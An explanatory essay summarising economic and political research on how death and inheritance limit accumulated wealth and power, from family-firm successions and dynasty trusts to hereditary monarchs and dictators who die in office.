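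In Carroll's model, the value of another dollar of spending falls quickly as a person spends more, while the value of another dollar of wealth falls slowly. Suppose an old person divides her money between an amount she spends, c, and an amount she keeps, w, both in units of $10,000. An extra unit of spending is worth 1/c² to her, and an extra unit of wealth is worth 1/(w + 100). She does best when the two are equal. With $100,000, she spends everything. With $3.2 million, she spends $200,000 and keeps $3 million. With $100 million, she spends $1 million, or 1%. People with the same tastes therefore keep a larger share of their money when they are richer, which makes only the rich seem obsessed with wealth.

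Other explanations besides Carroll's are that some people save for their children and others fear living to 100 with large medical bills. De Nardi, French and Jones found in 2010 that the risk of a long life with high medical costs explained much of why older Americans spend their savings so slowly. This explanation is convincing for a retired teacher but much less so for a billionaire. Few retirees buy annuities, although an income for life should appeal to people who fear outliving their money. Lee Lockwood argued in 2018 that not buying them fits people who want to leave bequests and can afford to do so.

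The evidence that people save in order to leave bequests is mixed. In 1987, Michael Hurd found that retired American parents did not run down their wealth more slowly than childless retirees, as would be expected if people saved mainly for their children. Twenty years later, Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that about three quarters of older single Americans did have a bequest motive, but having children did not distinguish them from the rest. Some may have wanted to leave money to a charity or to other relatives. Few people in either study were extremely rich.

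Estate tax returns give more direct evidence about the rich. Wojciech Kopczuk found in 2007 that wealthy Americans who died after an illness of months or years left taxable estates 15% to 20% smaller than those who died suddenly. He attributed the difference to late tax planning, because medical bills and lost income could not explain it. These people cared who received their money, but apparently not enough to part with it before they knew they were dying, even though planning earlier could have saved more tax.

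This is good evidence against the idea that the rich stop accumulating wealth because they see no use for money beyond their own lifetimes, but it has two weaknesses. People who spent their fortunes at 60 are no longer among the rich at 80, so those who remain rich are disproportionately people who like to save. Also, a founder whose shares double in value becomes richer without deciding to save more.

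Ordinary older people can also be surprisingly patient. In a survey of 116 Americans over 50, most wanted their spending to stay level or rise over the years even if their savings earned no interest. Their growing risk of death should have pushed them to spend sooner.

### Why evolution might produce impatience

Natural selection offers one explanation for why people discount the future. The anthropologist Alan Rogers argued in 1994 that it should favor a discount rate of about 2% a year. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a benefit that reaches the child one generation later counts half as much as the same benefit to the parent now. If a generation lasts 29 years, that works out to about 2.4% a year. Robson and Samuelson instead link the favored rate to mortality and population growth. In a growing population, an early birth counts for more because that child's descendants start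 multiplying sooner. They also show that disasters that kill many people at once can favor extra impatience about the present.

These theories fit long-term saving better than the rates of 28% or more in some experiments. Sozou's argument about unknown hazards, by contrast, concerns the shape of the curve, and a short calculation produces the hyperbola. If λ is the unknown hazard, and its possible values follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance that a reward survives a delay D is:

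∫₀^∞ e^(−λD) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

The discount rate also falls over time when only two hazards are possible. Suppose a promised reward has either a 5% or a 50% chance of disappearing each year, and both are equally likely. The average risk in the first year is 27.5%. If the reward is still on offer after ten years, the 50% hazard is very unlikely, and the risk for the next year is only about 5%.

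An agent that did not evolve would have no inherited fear of famine, and the length of a generation would not affect how it discounts the future. Its makers could give it any discount rate, including zero, though training might produce one they did not intend. But Sozou's argument applies to any agent that cannot be sure a promised reward will arrive. An ageless agent that valued the next century as much as today might still take a small gain now over a larger one later if it expected its rivals to break their promises or its owners to shut it down.

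## What happens to firms and fortunes when heirs take over

A founder who saves all her life still has to leave her business and money to somebody else. If the relatives who take over run the business badly or spend the money, death limits accumulation even when the founder planned for it for decades.

It is hard to measure how much heirs matter, because families do not choose successors at random. A founder may hand a healthy company to his daughter but a troubled one to an outsider. The daughter could then look like the better manager even if the two were equally able.

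### First-born sons in Denmark

Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, avoided this problem with a natural experiment based on the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. They studied 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies between 1994 and 2002, using official records to identify each executive's relatives. A relative took over in 39.0% of cases when the first child was a boy and in 29.4% when it was a girl. Parents could not choose the child's sex, so chance made family succession more likely at some companies than at others.

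Bennedsen and colleagues compared all the companies with a first-born son to all those with a first-born daughter, whoever took over. They measured operating profit as a percentage of assets, relative to the company's industry, and calculated how it changed from the three years before the succession to the three years after. On average, the change was 1.2 percentage points worse for companies with a first-born son. Out of 1,000 such companies, about 96 had a family successor only because the first child was a boy. If those 96 companies caused the whole difference, the change in their returns was worse by an average of 1.2 × 1,000/96, or about 12.5 points.

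The estimated loss from the full data is 12.6 percentage points, or about 9 after adjusting for the company's size, age and earlier profits. Both figures exceed the 6.5% that the companies earned on average. The estimates are very uncertain, and the larger one is statistically compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 4 to 21 points. Bennedsen and colleagues summarize the loss as at least 4 points.

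A simple comparison of family and outside successors shows a loss of only 0.8 to 1.4 points. One likely reason for the gap is that relatives tend to take over when a company's prospects are good, which hides some of the harm. The other is that the two methods cover different companies. The natural experiment measures the effect only where a child's sex decided whether a relative took over, so it provides little evidence about families who would have chosen a relative anyway. In industries where family succession was most common, the estimated loss was smaller and not statistically significant.

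The method also assumes that the first child's sex affects profits only through the choice of successor. In support, Bennedsen and colleagues found that companies in the two groups were similar in size, age and profitability when the executive left, and that the executives had equally large families. Domnisoru and Miller (2025), in *Planning for Family Succession*, are less sure. Among Finns still self-employed at 57, those with a first-born daughter had about 2.5% more children, apparently because some kept trying for a son. The difference is small, but owners who expect a son to take over may also run the business differently for years beforehand.

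Bennedsen and colleagues therefore tried a second test, using the deaths of chief executives to predict family succession, and estimated a loss of 3.7 points. This test has its own weakness, because a death can damage a company in other ways, but it also suggests that the simple comparison understates the loss.

Even the smaller estimated declines in return would matter for accumulating wealth if they lasted. A company that earned 6.5% a year and reinvested everything would grow 6.6-fold in thirty years. If its return were 1.4 points lower, it would grow 4.4-fold, and if 4 points lower, only 2.1-fold. The Danish data cover just a few years after each succession, but returns show no sign of recovering in that time.

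### Founders, children and other relatives

Large American companies show a similar pattern. *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2006) studied 335 successions at companies with a founding family or a large shareholder. Within three years, operating returns were 14% lower at companies that appointed a relative than at those that did not, equivalent to a return of 8.6% instead of 10%. The family successors were on average eight years younger than the other successors when they took over.

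Villalonga and Amit (2005), in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, compared companies run by founders with those run by their descendants, using 508 companies from the Fortune 500 list of the largest American firms. Market value averaged 3.12 times assets where the founder was chief executive and 1.74 times where a descendant was. After adjusting for other differences between companies, they found that this ratio was 1.16 higher at founders' companies than at companies with no founding family involved, and 0.23 lower at descendants' companies. More than four fifths of the adjusted gap between founders and descendants therefore came from the higher value of founders' companies, rather than the lower value of descendants' companies.

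Part of the founders' advantage is selection, since only extraordinarily successful companies reach the Fortune 500 in their founder's lifetime. Companies whose founder stayed on as chairman and hired an outside chief executive were worth 2.81 times assets, which was not significantly below the figure for companies whose founder held both jobs. Among descendants' companies, only those in the second generation did significantly worse than non-family companies. The third generation may have been more capable, or the weaker family companies may have been sold or dropped off the list by then.

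Domnisoru and Miller found no consistent underperformance by the children of departing executives in Finland. Revenue and employment fell when other relatives, such as spouses or siblings, took over, but the departing executives in those cases were about 45 on average, compared with 62 or 63 when a child took over. Someone who leaves at 45 may be leaving because of illness or trouble at the company. Their version of the first-child test was too imprecise to be conclusive. They also cite a Swedish study that found no harm from family succession in a simple comparison. The harm from family succession therefore seems to vary a good deal between countries and companies, and the large Danish estimates should not be applied to family firms in general.

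### Why heirs might do worse

Heirs could disappoint because the family has very few candidates, because exceptional parents usually have less exceptional children, or because someone who is sure to inherit has less reason to work. The first two are easy to confuse, but a simple calculation separates them.

Suppose managerial ability follows a bell curve, and a founder is 3 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between parent and child is 0.5, the founder's children will be 1.5 above average, on average. This is regression toward the mean, and it happens even if the parents do everything right. Choosing the better of two children raises the expected figure to about 2.0, while the best of 100 outside applicants would be at about 2.5. The successor would therefore be expected to fall about half a standard deviation below the founder after a wide search, and about one standard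 deviation below if the choice is limited to two children.

Regression to the mean is the only one of the three causes that follows from death itself. A family can widen its search or make an heir compete for the job, but it cannot expect to find someone as exceptional as the founder.

Japanese business families have long widened their choice of heirs by adopting adults. A family may adopt a talented manager, often marrying him to a daughter, and make him the heir. *Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) describes the carmaker Suzuki, where Osamu Suzuki was the fourth adopted heir in a row to run the company. He chose his son-in-law over his own son to succeed him. The paper reports the following average returns on assets, from data on 1,367 listed companies between 1962 and 2000.

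| Who ran the company | Return on assets |
|---|---|
| Founder | 7.1% |
| Adopted son or son-in-law | 5.8% |
| Heir by blood | 4.6% |
| Hired manager, with the family still a major shareholder | 3.8% |
| No founding family involved | 4.2% |

After adjustments for industry, size and age, the difference between founders and adopted heirs was no longer statistically significant. Returns also rose by 2.2 points more when an adopted son or son-in-law took over than when a blood relative did, though the first group included only 42 successions. Adopted heirs were twice as likely as blood heirs to have a degree from a university that admits students strictly on merit. These results fit the idea that a small pool of candidates is a large part of the problem.

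*Underperformance in Family Successions* (Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson, 2025) examined about 2,400 successions in Norway and found that family members who came in from jobs elsewhere did as well as hired professionals. Those who had already spent years in the family company did worse, and they accounted for the whole gap between relatives and hired professionals. At least 45% of them had never worked full-time anywhere else. The difference remained among first-born sons, where each family has only one candidate.

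Kustec and colleagues think that people who have only worked for their parents absorb the family's habits and are slow to question them. Companies run by heirs with outside experience grew faster and had higher turnover of managers. But more talented children may get better offers from other employers, so the Norwegian results could reflect differences in ability. *Leave the family firm before you lead it*, ECGI's summary of the study, says the researchers could not completely rule this out.

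The third cause is weak incentives, an idea that goes back to the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who thought inherited wealth deadens talent and energy. In 1993 the economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found that Americans who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to stop working as those who inherited less than $25,000. Pérez-González found that the poor results of family successors were concentrated among the 45% who had not attended a selective college. Returns at companies run by these successors were about 25% lower than at those run by outsiders, while companies run by relatives from selective colleges showed no significant shortfall. Either low ability or lack of effort could keep a rich family's child out of a selective college, so this result fits both explanations.

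In Japan, even blood heirs did better than hired managers on most measures. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that a son works harder if he knows his father could adopt a replacement. But adoption would also let families replace the least able sons before they took over, and the data cannot show which effect is larger.

Succession may reduce the quality of management, but the prospect of an heir can strengthen a company beforehand, because a founder without a successor has less reason to invest for the long run. Domnisoru and Miller cite research finding that having a potential successor led Japanese family firms to grow more and spend more on information technology. Under China's one-child policy, founders with fewer children reinvested less of their profits.

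### A fortune divided three times

A family can avoid the risk of an incompetent heir by hiring managers to run the company, or by selling it and buying a broad range of shares. The family still has to deal with spending, taxes and a growing number of relatives.

Suppose a founder dies with $1 billion. Each person in the family has three children, and each generation holds its inheritance for thirty years. The money earns 5% a year after inflation, the heirs spend 3%, and a 40% tax applies at every death. (This is the top rate of the American federal estate tax, and the example ignores exemptions.)

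| Generation | Number of heirs | Family's total after tax | Each heir's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3 | $600 million | $200 million |
| Grandchildren | 9 | $652 million | $72 million |
| Great-grandchildren | 27 | $709 million | $26 million |

The family as a whole is still rich after sixty years, and its total wealth has grown slightly since the first tax bill. But no great-grandchild has more than 3% of what the founder had, and all 27 together could not buy what the founder could alone.

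Without the tax, each great-grandchild would receive $122 million. If the heirs spent nothing, each would receive $149 million even with the tax. Leaving everything to one child in each generation would have the largest effect, because a single great-grandchild would receive all $709 million. European nobles used primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, to keep fortunes together in this way, though it leaves no choice of heir.

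A founder who never died would avoid both the division among heirs and the tax on death. With the same spending and returns, she would have $3.3 billion after the sixty years. In this example, death reduces the family's total wealth by almost four fifths and the largest individual fortune by more than 99%. Governments would probably change the tax rules if rich people stopped dying, so the figure for the family's total wealth is less reliable than the one for the largest fortune.

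### How long families stay rich

Lists of the richest people change quickly. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found that only 34 of the 400 people on the first *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, in 1982, were still on the list in 2014. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the share of people on the list who had grown up wealthy fell from 60% in 1982 to 32% in 2011.

However, a fortune can grow and still fall off the list, because the minimum needed to stay on it also rises. The smallest fortune on the list rose from about $75 million in 1982 to $1.55 billion in 2014, or almost 10% a year before inflation. A fortune at the bottom of the 1982 list that grew by 5% a year after inflation would have dropped off, even though its real value had increased nearly fivefold. Turnover on rich lists is therefore good evidence that new fortunes overtake old ones, but weak evidence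 that the old ones disappear.

Studies of surnames find that family advantages can last much longer. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's 1427 tax records with those of the city's taxpayers in 2011. They estimated that a 1% difference in earnings between two families in 1427 went with a difference of about 0.04% between people with the same surnames in 2011. If one family earned ten times as much as another in 1427, its modern namesakes would earn about 10% more. It is remarkable that any advantage remains after some twenty generations, but almost all of the original gap has disappeared. A shared surname does not prove descent, and the comparison leaves out families that died out or left Florence.

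The economic historian Gregory Clark used rare surnames in several countries to argue that families keep about three quarters of their advantage or disadvantage in each generation. At that rate, 24% of an advantage would remain after five generations. If families kept 40%, which is closer to many direct comparisons of parents' and children's incomes, only 1% would remain. Clark explains the difference by arguing that income in any one generation depends partly on luck, while an underlying social ability passes down more reliably. Critics such as the economist Gary Solon object that averages for whole surname groups may also reflect advantages from a shared ethnicity or region.

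Even if Clark is right, a family's lasting advantage is only a better than average chance of becoming a doctor or owning a house. That would do little for a founder who wanted descendants to hold a controlling share of an industry.

### Trusts that outlive the family's plans

A trust can prevent much of the division in the example. The founder gives property to trustees, who manage it under written instructions and pay the income to the heirs. The heirs cannot sell or divide the capital, and because they do not own it, their deaths need not trigger a tax.

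English courts began to limit such arrangements in the seventeenth century so that the dead could not control property forever. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, an interest in a trust must become certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. If a founder names a newborn granddaughter who lives to 90, the trust can tie up the property for about 111 years.

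Many American states have since abolished the rule or extended the limit to several centuries. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and Florida now allows trusts to last 1,000 years. The changes accelerated after Congress reformed the tax on transfers that skip a generation in 1986, because a family could put an exempt sum into a trust and avoid the tax for as long as the trust lasted. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion had moved to states without the rule by 2003. The exemption is $15 million per person in 2026, so it directly protects only a small part of a billionaire's fortune.

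These trusts are too young to show whether a fortune can survive for centuries, but older attempts were disappointing. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow untouched until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. This alarmed Parliament, which restricted such accumulation in 1800. At 5% a year, the money would have grown about twentyfold by 1859, when the courts settled who should receive it, but after decades of lawsuits and poor management it was worth little more than at the start.

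Benjamin Franklin tried something similar with charitable gifts, which are mostly exempt from the rule against perpetuities. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen at 5% interest. The cities were to spend most of the money after a century and let the rest grow for another. Franklin expected each fund to reach more than £4 million after 200 years, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. In 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million.

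## How political heirs and hereditary monarchs perform

Politicians cannot bequeath elected office, but political families often hold on to power. George reports in *Like Father, Like Son?* (2019) that nearly half of democratic countries have elected more than one head of state from the same family. In census data from 30 democracies, people whose fathers were politicians were about 110 times as likely to enter politics as other people. The corresponding ratio was 53 for medicine and about 5 for the average occupation.

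These families may just be more talented or more interested in politics. In *Political Dynasties* (2009), Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder tested whether holding office itself helps a politician's relatives, using members of the US House of Representatives who were seeking re-election for the first time. Members who won or lost by less than 2.5% of the vote should be similar, since luck largely decides such close races. Of 267 narrow winners, 8.2% later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6% of 253 narrow losers.

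That is only about 22 winners and 9 losers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the gap was similar among members who won or lost by less than 5% (7.8% against 4.0%). Some of the losers later returned to Congress, so the gap understates the effect of serving longer. After allowing for this, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that serving more than one term roughly doubles the chance that a relative will later enter Congress.

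Members of Congress whose relatives had served there before them were less likely than other members to have held public office before, more likely to represent the state where they were born, and less common where the parties competed closely. This suggests that families pass on contacts and a familiar name more than skill, although the researchers did not measure these separately.

### Founders who hope for an heir

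George's study of India separates two effects of political dynasties. A politician who hopes to pass on a seat has a reason to care what voters will think of the family in twenty years, and so may work harder. But the heir starts with voters who are already loyal to the family, and may be able to neglect them and still win.

In India's 2024 election, about one in four candidates from the two main parties had political relatives, according to The Star's *Political legatees a worrying trend in Indian politics* (2024). Members of parliament have no term limits, and each can direct about $1 million a year to local projects.

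The effect of hoping for a political heir is hard to measure, because a very good politician may both serve voters well and found a dynasty. George therefore compared Indian MPs who had a son with MPs who had the same number of children but only daughters. Women face high barriers in Indian politics and make up only 9% of candidates, and MPs with a son were about twice as likely to found a dynasty. The two groups were otherwise similar in age, education, occupation and political background.

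MPs with a son were 2 percentage points more likely to complete a local project, compared with a usual completion rate of 83%. They were also 6 points more likely to hold the quarterly meetings at which MPs are supposed to check on local officials, and voters rated their work slightly higher. George found no sign that MPs with a son bought more votes.

These differences are surprisingly large, because having a son raised the chance of founding a dynasty only from about 1.5% to 3.3%. If only the extra 1.8 in every 100 MPs who went on to found a dynasty had changed their behavior, the rate of meetings could not have risen by 6 points. Many other MPs must have worked harder for a succession that never happened, or else having a son affects politicians in some other way. The Communist parties have strong norms against dynasties, and in their strongholds, places whose MPs had sons did not develop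 faster. This supports the idea that hope of a political heir was the cause.

Changes to constituency boundaries let George estimate what dynasty founders did for the villages they represented. In Hamirpur, for example, Anurag Thakur took over the seat of his father, Prem Kumar Dhumal. By then, some of the father's old villages had moved to a neighboring constituency, so they had experienced the founder but not the heir. Across India, villages like these were slightly richer than others in their new constituency, with each year under a founder raising a village's wealth rank by an estimated 0.3 percentiles. This estimate could partly reflect founders' talent, so the comparison of sons and daughters is better evidence about motives.

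### Heirs with inherited voters

George used state and national elections since 2003 to compare places where an heir narrowly beat a candidate from outside a dynasty with places where an heir narrowly lost to one. The two groups were similar before the election, but the places where the heir won did worse afterwards. Each year under a narrowly elected heir lowered a village's wealth rank by 2.6 percentiles. In *Good Fathers & Lemon Sons*, George describes a village in the middle of the ranking that falls to the 38th percentile after one term.

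That is a very large effect for one politician. Indian parliamentary constituencies average about two million people, so an MP's project budget is roughly 50 cents per person per year. Most of the harm would have to come through an MP's influence over officials and government programs.

Heirs who struggle to win despite a famous name may also be unusually weak. A party-wide drop in support, however, can push a strong heir into a close race. George used such swings to estimate the effect of a more typical heir, who would normally win by about 9.5 points. The table multiplies the yearly estimates by five to approximate the effect over a full term.

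| Who represents the village | Change in wealth rank per year | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Heir with a typical lead | −0.6 | −3 |
| Heir who narrowly won | −2.6 | −13 |

If these effects simply add up, a founder who serves for fifteen years raises a village by 4.5 percentiles. A typical heir would undo that gain in seven and a half years, and a narrowly elected heir would undo it in less than two years.

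Inherited votes seem to be part of the reason. When boundary changes gave an heir 10% more overlap with the father's old constituency, the same heir won about 1.1 points more of the vote and completed 0.14 points fewer projects. The median heir had 60% overlap, which implies a shortfall of 0.84 points in completed projects. The whole gap between heirs and other politicians was 2.4 points, so inherited votes explain roughly a third of it, or about 40% by George's own reckoning. (The introduction to the study gives a figure of 2.8 points for each 10% of overlap, but that would make this one cause several times larger than the entire gap.)

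Lower ability may explain some of the rest. Sons-in-law were 4.4 percentage points more likely than sons to complete projects, and a family has more choice over whom a daughter marries than over which sons it has. The Japanese families whose firms did well under adopted heirs also had more choice over who took over.

Over two generations, the harm outweighed the benefit. Places whose early MPs had sons developed faster at first but were poorer by 2012, after many of those sons had taken over. George estimates an average loss of 1.6 percentiles of wealth rank for each year of dynastic rule. George describes the results behind this figure as statistically significant at the 15% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, so it is less certain than the others.

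### Inheritance as a bargain

National leaders have more power than an Indian MP, and many do not depend on voters. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) studied leaders of 197 countries between 1874 and 2004, counting a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. It compared economic growth where courts, legislatures or other groups could restrain the leader with growth where such constraints were weak. Average yearly growth was as follows.

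| | Weak constraints | Strong constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary leader | 1.92% | 1.50% |
| Other leader | 0.89% | 1.94% |

At these rates, an economy with weak constraints would grow by about 77% in thirty years under hereditary leaders and 30% under others. The growth advantage rose to 1.76 percentage points a year once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Hereditary leaders made no significant difference to growth where constraints were strong.

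Besley and Reynal-Querol explain this as an unwritten long-term contract between a ruling family and the people who can decide who rules, such as army officers, nobles or party officials. The ruler governs well, and in return these people accept the ruler's child as the next leader, even an unpopular one. They keep the agreement because they expect that breaking it would lead to a series of rulers with no reason to govern well. The contract works only if they care enough about the future to put up with a leader they dislike.

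The ruler also has to gain from the agreement. Suppose that B is what a child's succession is worth to the ruler, c is the cost of governing well, and q is the chance that the child would be popular enough to take over even if the parent governed badly. The ruler will govern well if:

(1 − q)B > c

Suppose a child's succession is worth 10 to a ruler, who can secure it by governing well but must give up 3 to do so. If the child has a 50% chance of succeeding anyway, governing well gains the ruler 5, more than the 3 given up. If the chance is 80%, the gain is only 2, so the ruler will not govern well. An heir's popularity can therefore weaken a ruler's incentive to govern well, much as loyal voters weaken an Indian heir's. Strong courts and legislatures remove the need to reward good government with a child's succession, because they can force even a childless ruler to govern reasonably well.

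Some evidence suggests that elites enforce such agreements. The yearly chance that hereditary rule would end averaged 4.7%, and it was 2.6 percentage points higher when average economic growth over the previous five years was 1 point lower.

But this also suggests another explanation for the growth figures. If poor growth ends dynasties, children will mostly inherit countries that are already doing well, and they may look like better rulers than they are. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against treating their results as proof of cause and effect. Hereditary leaders under weak constraints stayed in office for about twice as long as others (11.7 years against 5.7), but long reigns explain little of their growth advantage, which fell only to 1.54 points after allowing for age and time in office. The hope of passing on power could explain more, but the researchers could not observe it directly.

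The Indian results seem to conflict with this, since heirs there did worse than other politicians. The two studies could both be right if it matters who can punish a bad heir. A small group of generals or nobles may be able to end a dynasty that fails them, while voters who support a family out of loyalty are slow to remove it. Hereditary leaders also had no growth advantage in countries with strong constraints, and India has such constraints in its courts and competitive elections.

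### The uneven ability of kings

Even if a ruler governs well for a child's sake, the child may not be capable of ruling. European monarchies are useful for measuring how much a ruler's ability matters, because fixed rules usually gave the throne to the next in line regardless of ability. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. Its main ratings of rulers' intellect come from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who published them in 1913. Woods judged 123 of the rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and the rest in between.

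States did better under rulers whom historians considered capable, but historians may have thought a king capable because his country prospered. To avoid this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer used rulers' inbreeding, which tends to reduce mental ability. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries without knowing of this danger. The usual measure of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings.

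Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, had the highest inbreeding coefficient in the data, at 25.4%. His parents were uncle and niece, and repeated marriages between relatives among their ancestors doubled the coefficient. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759 from a different dynasty, had a coefficient of only 3.9%, and historians regard him as one of the most successful rulers of his time.

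The same pattern appears across the whole group. Compared with a less inbred ruler, one who was one standard deviation more inbred lost about 5% of the state's territory and about 4% of its urban population over a reign. Neither measure depends on anyone's opinion of the rulers. Using inbreeding to predict ability, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated that a ruler one standard deviation more capable expanded territory by 16% and urban population by 14%. Capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles.

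A king might have married a cousin because his state was weak and needed an ally, and that weakness could explain both the inbreeding and the later losses. Ottinger and Voigtländer checked this by using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' own, and found similar results. Woods thought that marriage among successful royal families produced better rulers, so any bias in his ratings should have hidden the harm from inbreeding.

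The study shows that a ruler's ability mattered, but not how a typical heir compares with a leader chosen another way. Most modern political families do not marry their cousins, so their heirs avoid this cause of low ability. The heirs' ability still tends to regress toward the mean, as it does among the children of exceptional business founders.

Parliaments could protect a state from an incapable heir. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability had no detectable effect on territory or urban population where the monarch's authority was substantially limited. The estimate for these constrained rulers is less precise, but English history is consistent with it. England did better under able monarchs before 1600, but not afterwards, when Parliament grew stronger.

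A king who wanted his state to survive an incapable heir therefore had good reason to strengthen parliament, but this would have left less power to a capable one. Besley and Reynal-Querol found that growth was higher under hereditary leaders only where constraints on them were weak, which is also where an incapable heir could do the most damage.

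## What changes when a ruler dies in office

Most autocrats lose power before they die, and when one dies in office, his colleagues usually keep the regime going. Both facts are evidence against the idea that death ends bad rule. But the few rulers who hold on into old age are often the most powerful, and their deaths can change a country's policies even if the regime survives.

### How long rulers would last without aging

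Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that authoritarian rulers, who keep power for about twelve years on average, would keep it four years longer if they did not age. He gave this estimate in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). Caplan, by contrast, gave Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia if he had never aged.

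Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that is common in medical research. It compares leaders who lost power at a given point in their rule with those who were still in office at the same point, and estimates how much age adds to the danger. In its simplest form:

h = h₀(t) × e^(b × age)

Here h is the yearly hazard of losing power, h₀(t) is the part that depends on how long the leader has ruled, and b measures the effect of age. If b is 0.03, a 70-year-old ruler faces about 1.8 times the risk of a 50-year-old who has ruled for as long. A researcher can model a world without aging by holding every ruler's age fixed and recalculating how long they would last.

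Sandberg found that the risk to a ruler is high at first, because he has many enemies, and falls as he gets rid of them. It then stays low for a while before slowly rising, partly because of aging. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) reports a similar pattern for Roman emperors, whose risk of violent death fell for the first 13 years and then rose quickly. Because these deaths were violent, illness is not the only possible reason for danger late in a reign.

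Curing aging would lengthen the average reign only slightly, because most rulers are overthrown before they grow old. Suppose 100 rulers take power at age 50, and each has an 8% chance of being overthrown every year. Within 20 years, rivals would have removed about 81 of them. A cure for aging could help the other 19, but they would last only about twelve more years on average before they were overthrown too. Even if old age would otherwise have killed all 19 at 70, the cure would add little more than two years to the average reign.

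Sandberg's own figures imply a somewhat larger role for aging. If the risk of a reign ending is the same every year, an average reign of twelve years means an annual risk of 1/12, or 8.3%, and an average of sixteen years means 6.3%. The difference, which would be due to aging, is about a quarter of the total risk. Some of that quarter may be coups, because a sick ruler's supporters know he will soon be unable to reward them and may look for a replacement.

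Sandberg does not appear to have published the full analysis. In the interview he described it as a little statistical model he had been playing around with, and he gave no margin of error. The four-year figure is best read as a rough estimate for a typical ruler.

### The rare ruler who might last for centuries

The rare ruler who could hold power for centuries may be more worrying than the typical one. *Against immortality?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that immortality would have made it much more likely that some past dictator conquered the world and kept it. When a reader pointed to Sandberg's estimate, the post's author found it only somewhat reassuring, replying that if 2% of dictators could find a way to hold their countries for a thousand years or more, existing data would probably be too sparse to show it.

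Such a small group could matter more than all the others combined. Suppose that 98 out of 100 ageless rulers would last 16 years on average and the other two would last 1,000. The average reign would be about 36 years, and a country that drew its rulers at random from these 100 would, in the long run, spend more than half its time under rulers who last 1,000 years.

Past data cannot settle whether such rulers exist, because the candidates have always died of old age before anyone could find out. If ten firmly established dictators each had a 0.1% yearly risk of overthrow, there would be about an 85% chance that all ten went sixteen years without being overthrown. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance would still be about 20%. An observer who saw all ten last that long could not confidently tell which risk they faced, although an ageless ruler would last about a thousand years on average at the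 lower risk and a hundred at the higher.

Available evidence suggests that aging matters much more to established rulers than Sandberg's average implies. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examined how autocrats other than monarchs left office between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, death was the most common exit, at 31%, followed by protests at 24%. Coups accounted for 10%. Death accounted for 40% of exits among long-serving personalist rulers, who concentrate power in their own hands, and for 50% among those who were also at least 65.

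Rulers in this last group held power for 36 years on average. If death caused half of their exits and the risks stayed constant, eliminating death would double the time they had left after their twentieth year in power, from about 16 years to 32. That is a gain of 16 years instead of four, but a thousand-year reign would still require a ruler about thirty times safer from overthrow than these men were.

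Dictators may be getting safer from overthrow, however. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. He attributes the rise mainly to longer lives and better strategies for keeping power. As overthrow becomes rarer, a cure for aging would lengthen reigns by more. If the risk of overthrow in Sandberg's example fell by half, to 3.1% a year, and the risk from aging stayed the same, a cure would extend the average reign by about 13 years.

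One reader of *Against immortality?* objected that a cure for aging would also keep alive the many talented people who oppose dictators. The reader argued that because dictators lead more dangerous lives, their opponents should increasingly outnumber them over time. The author accepted that this might work if immortality began today, but worried that a dictator would use violence against those very opponents.

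### Regimes usually survive

A ruler's death may not end bad rule. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They counted a regime as surviving if the same group stayed in power under the same basic rules. Their summary for the political science site Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, gives the following comparison.

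| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |

When a regime did collapse after a ruler's death, another autocracy replaced it 70% of the time. So only about 4% of deaths, or roughly three of the 79, led to democracy within a year, compared with about 26% of other exits from office.

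These numbers do not show that death stabilizes a regime. Coups and revolts are often attempts to destroy a regime, so naturally fewer regimes survive them. Rulers who die in office are also a selected group, because they had spent sixteen years on average defeating or buying off their opponents. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain in *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), such a ruler leaves behind people who supported him to the end and want to keep their privileges. They have good reason to agree quickly on a successor.

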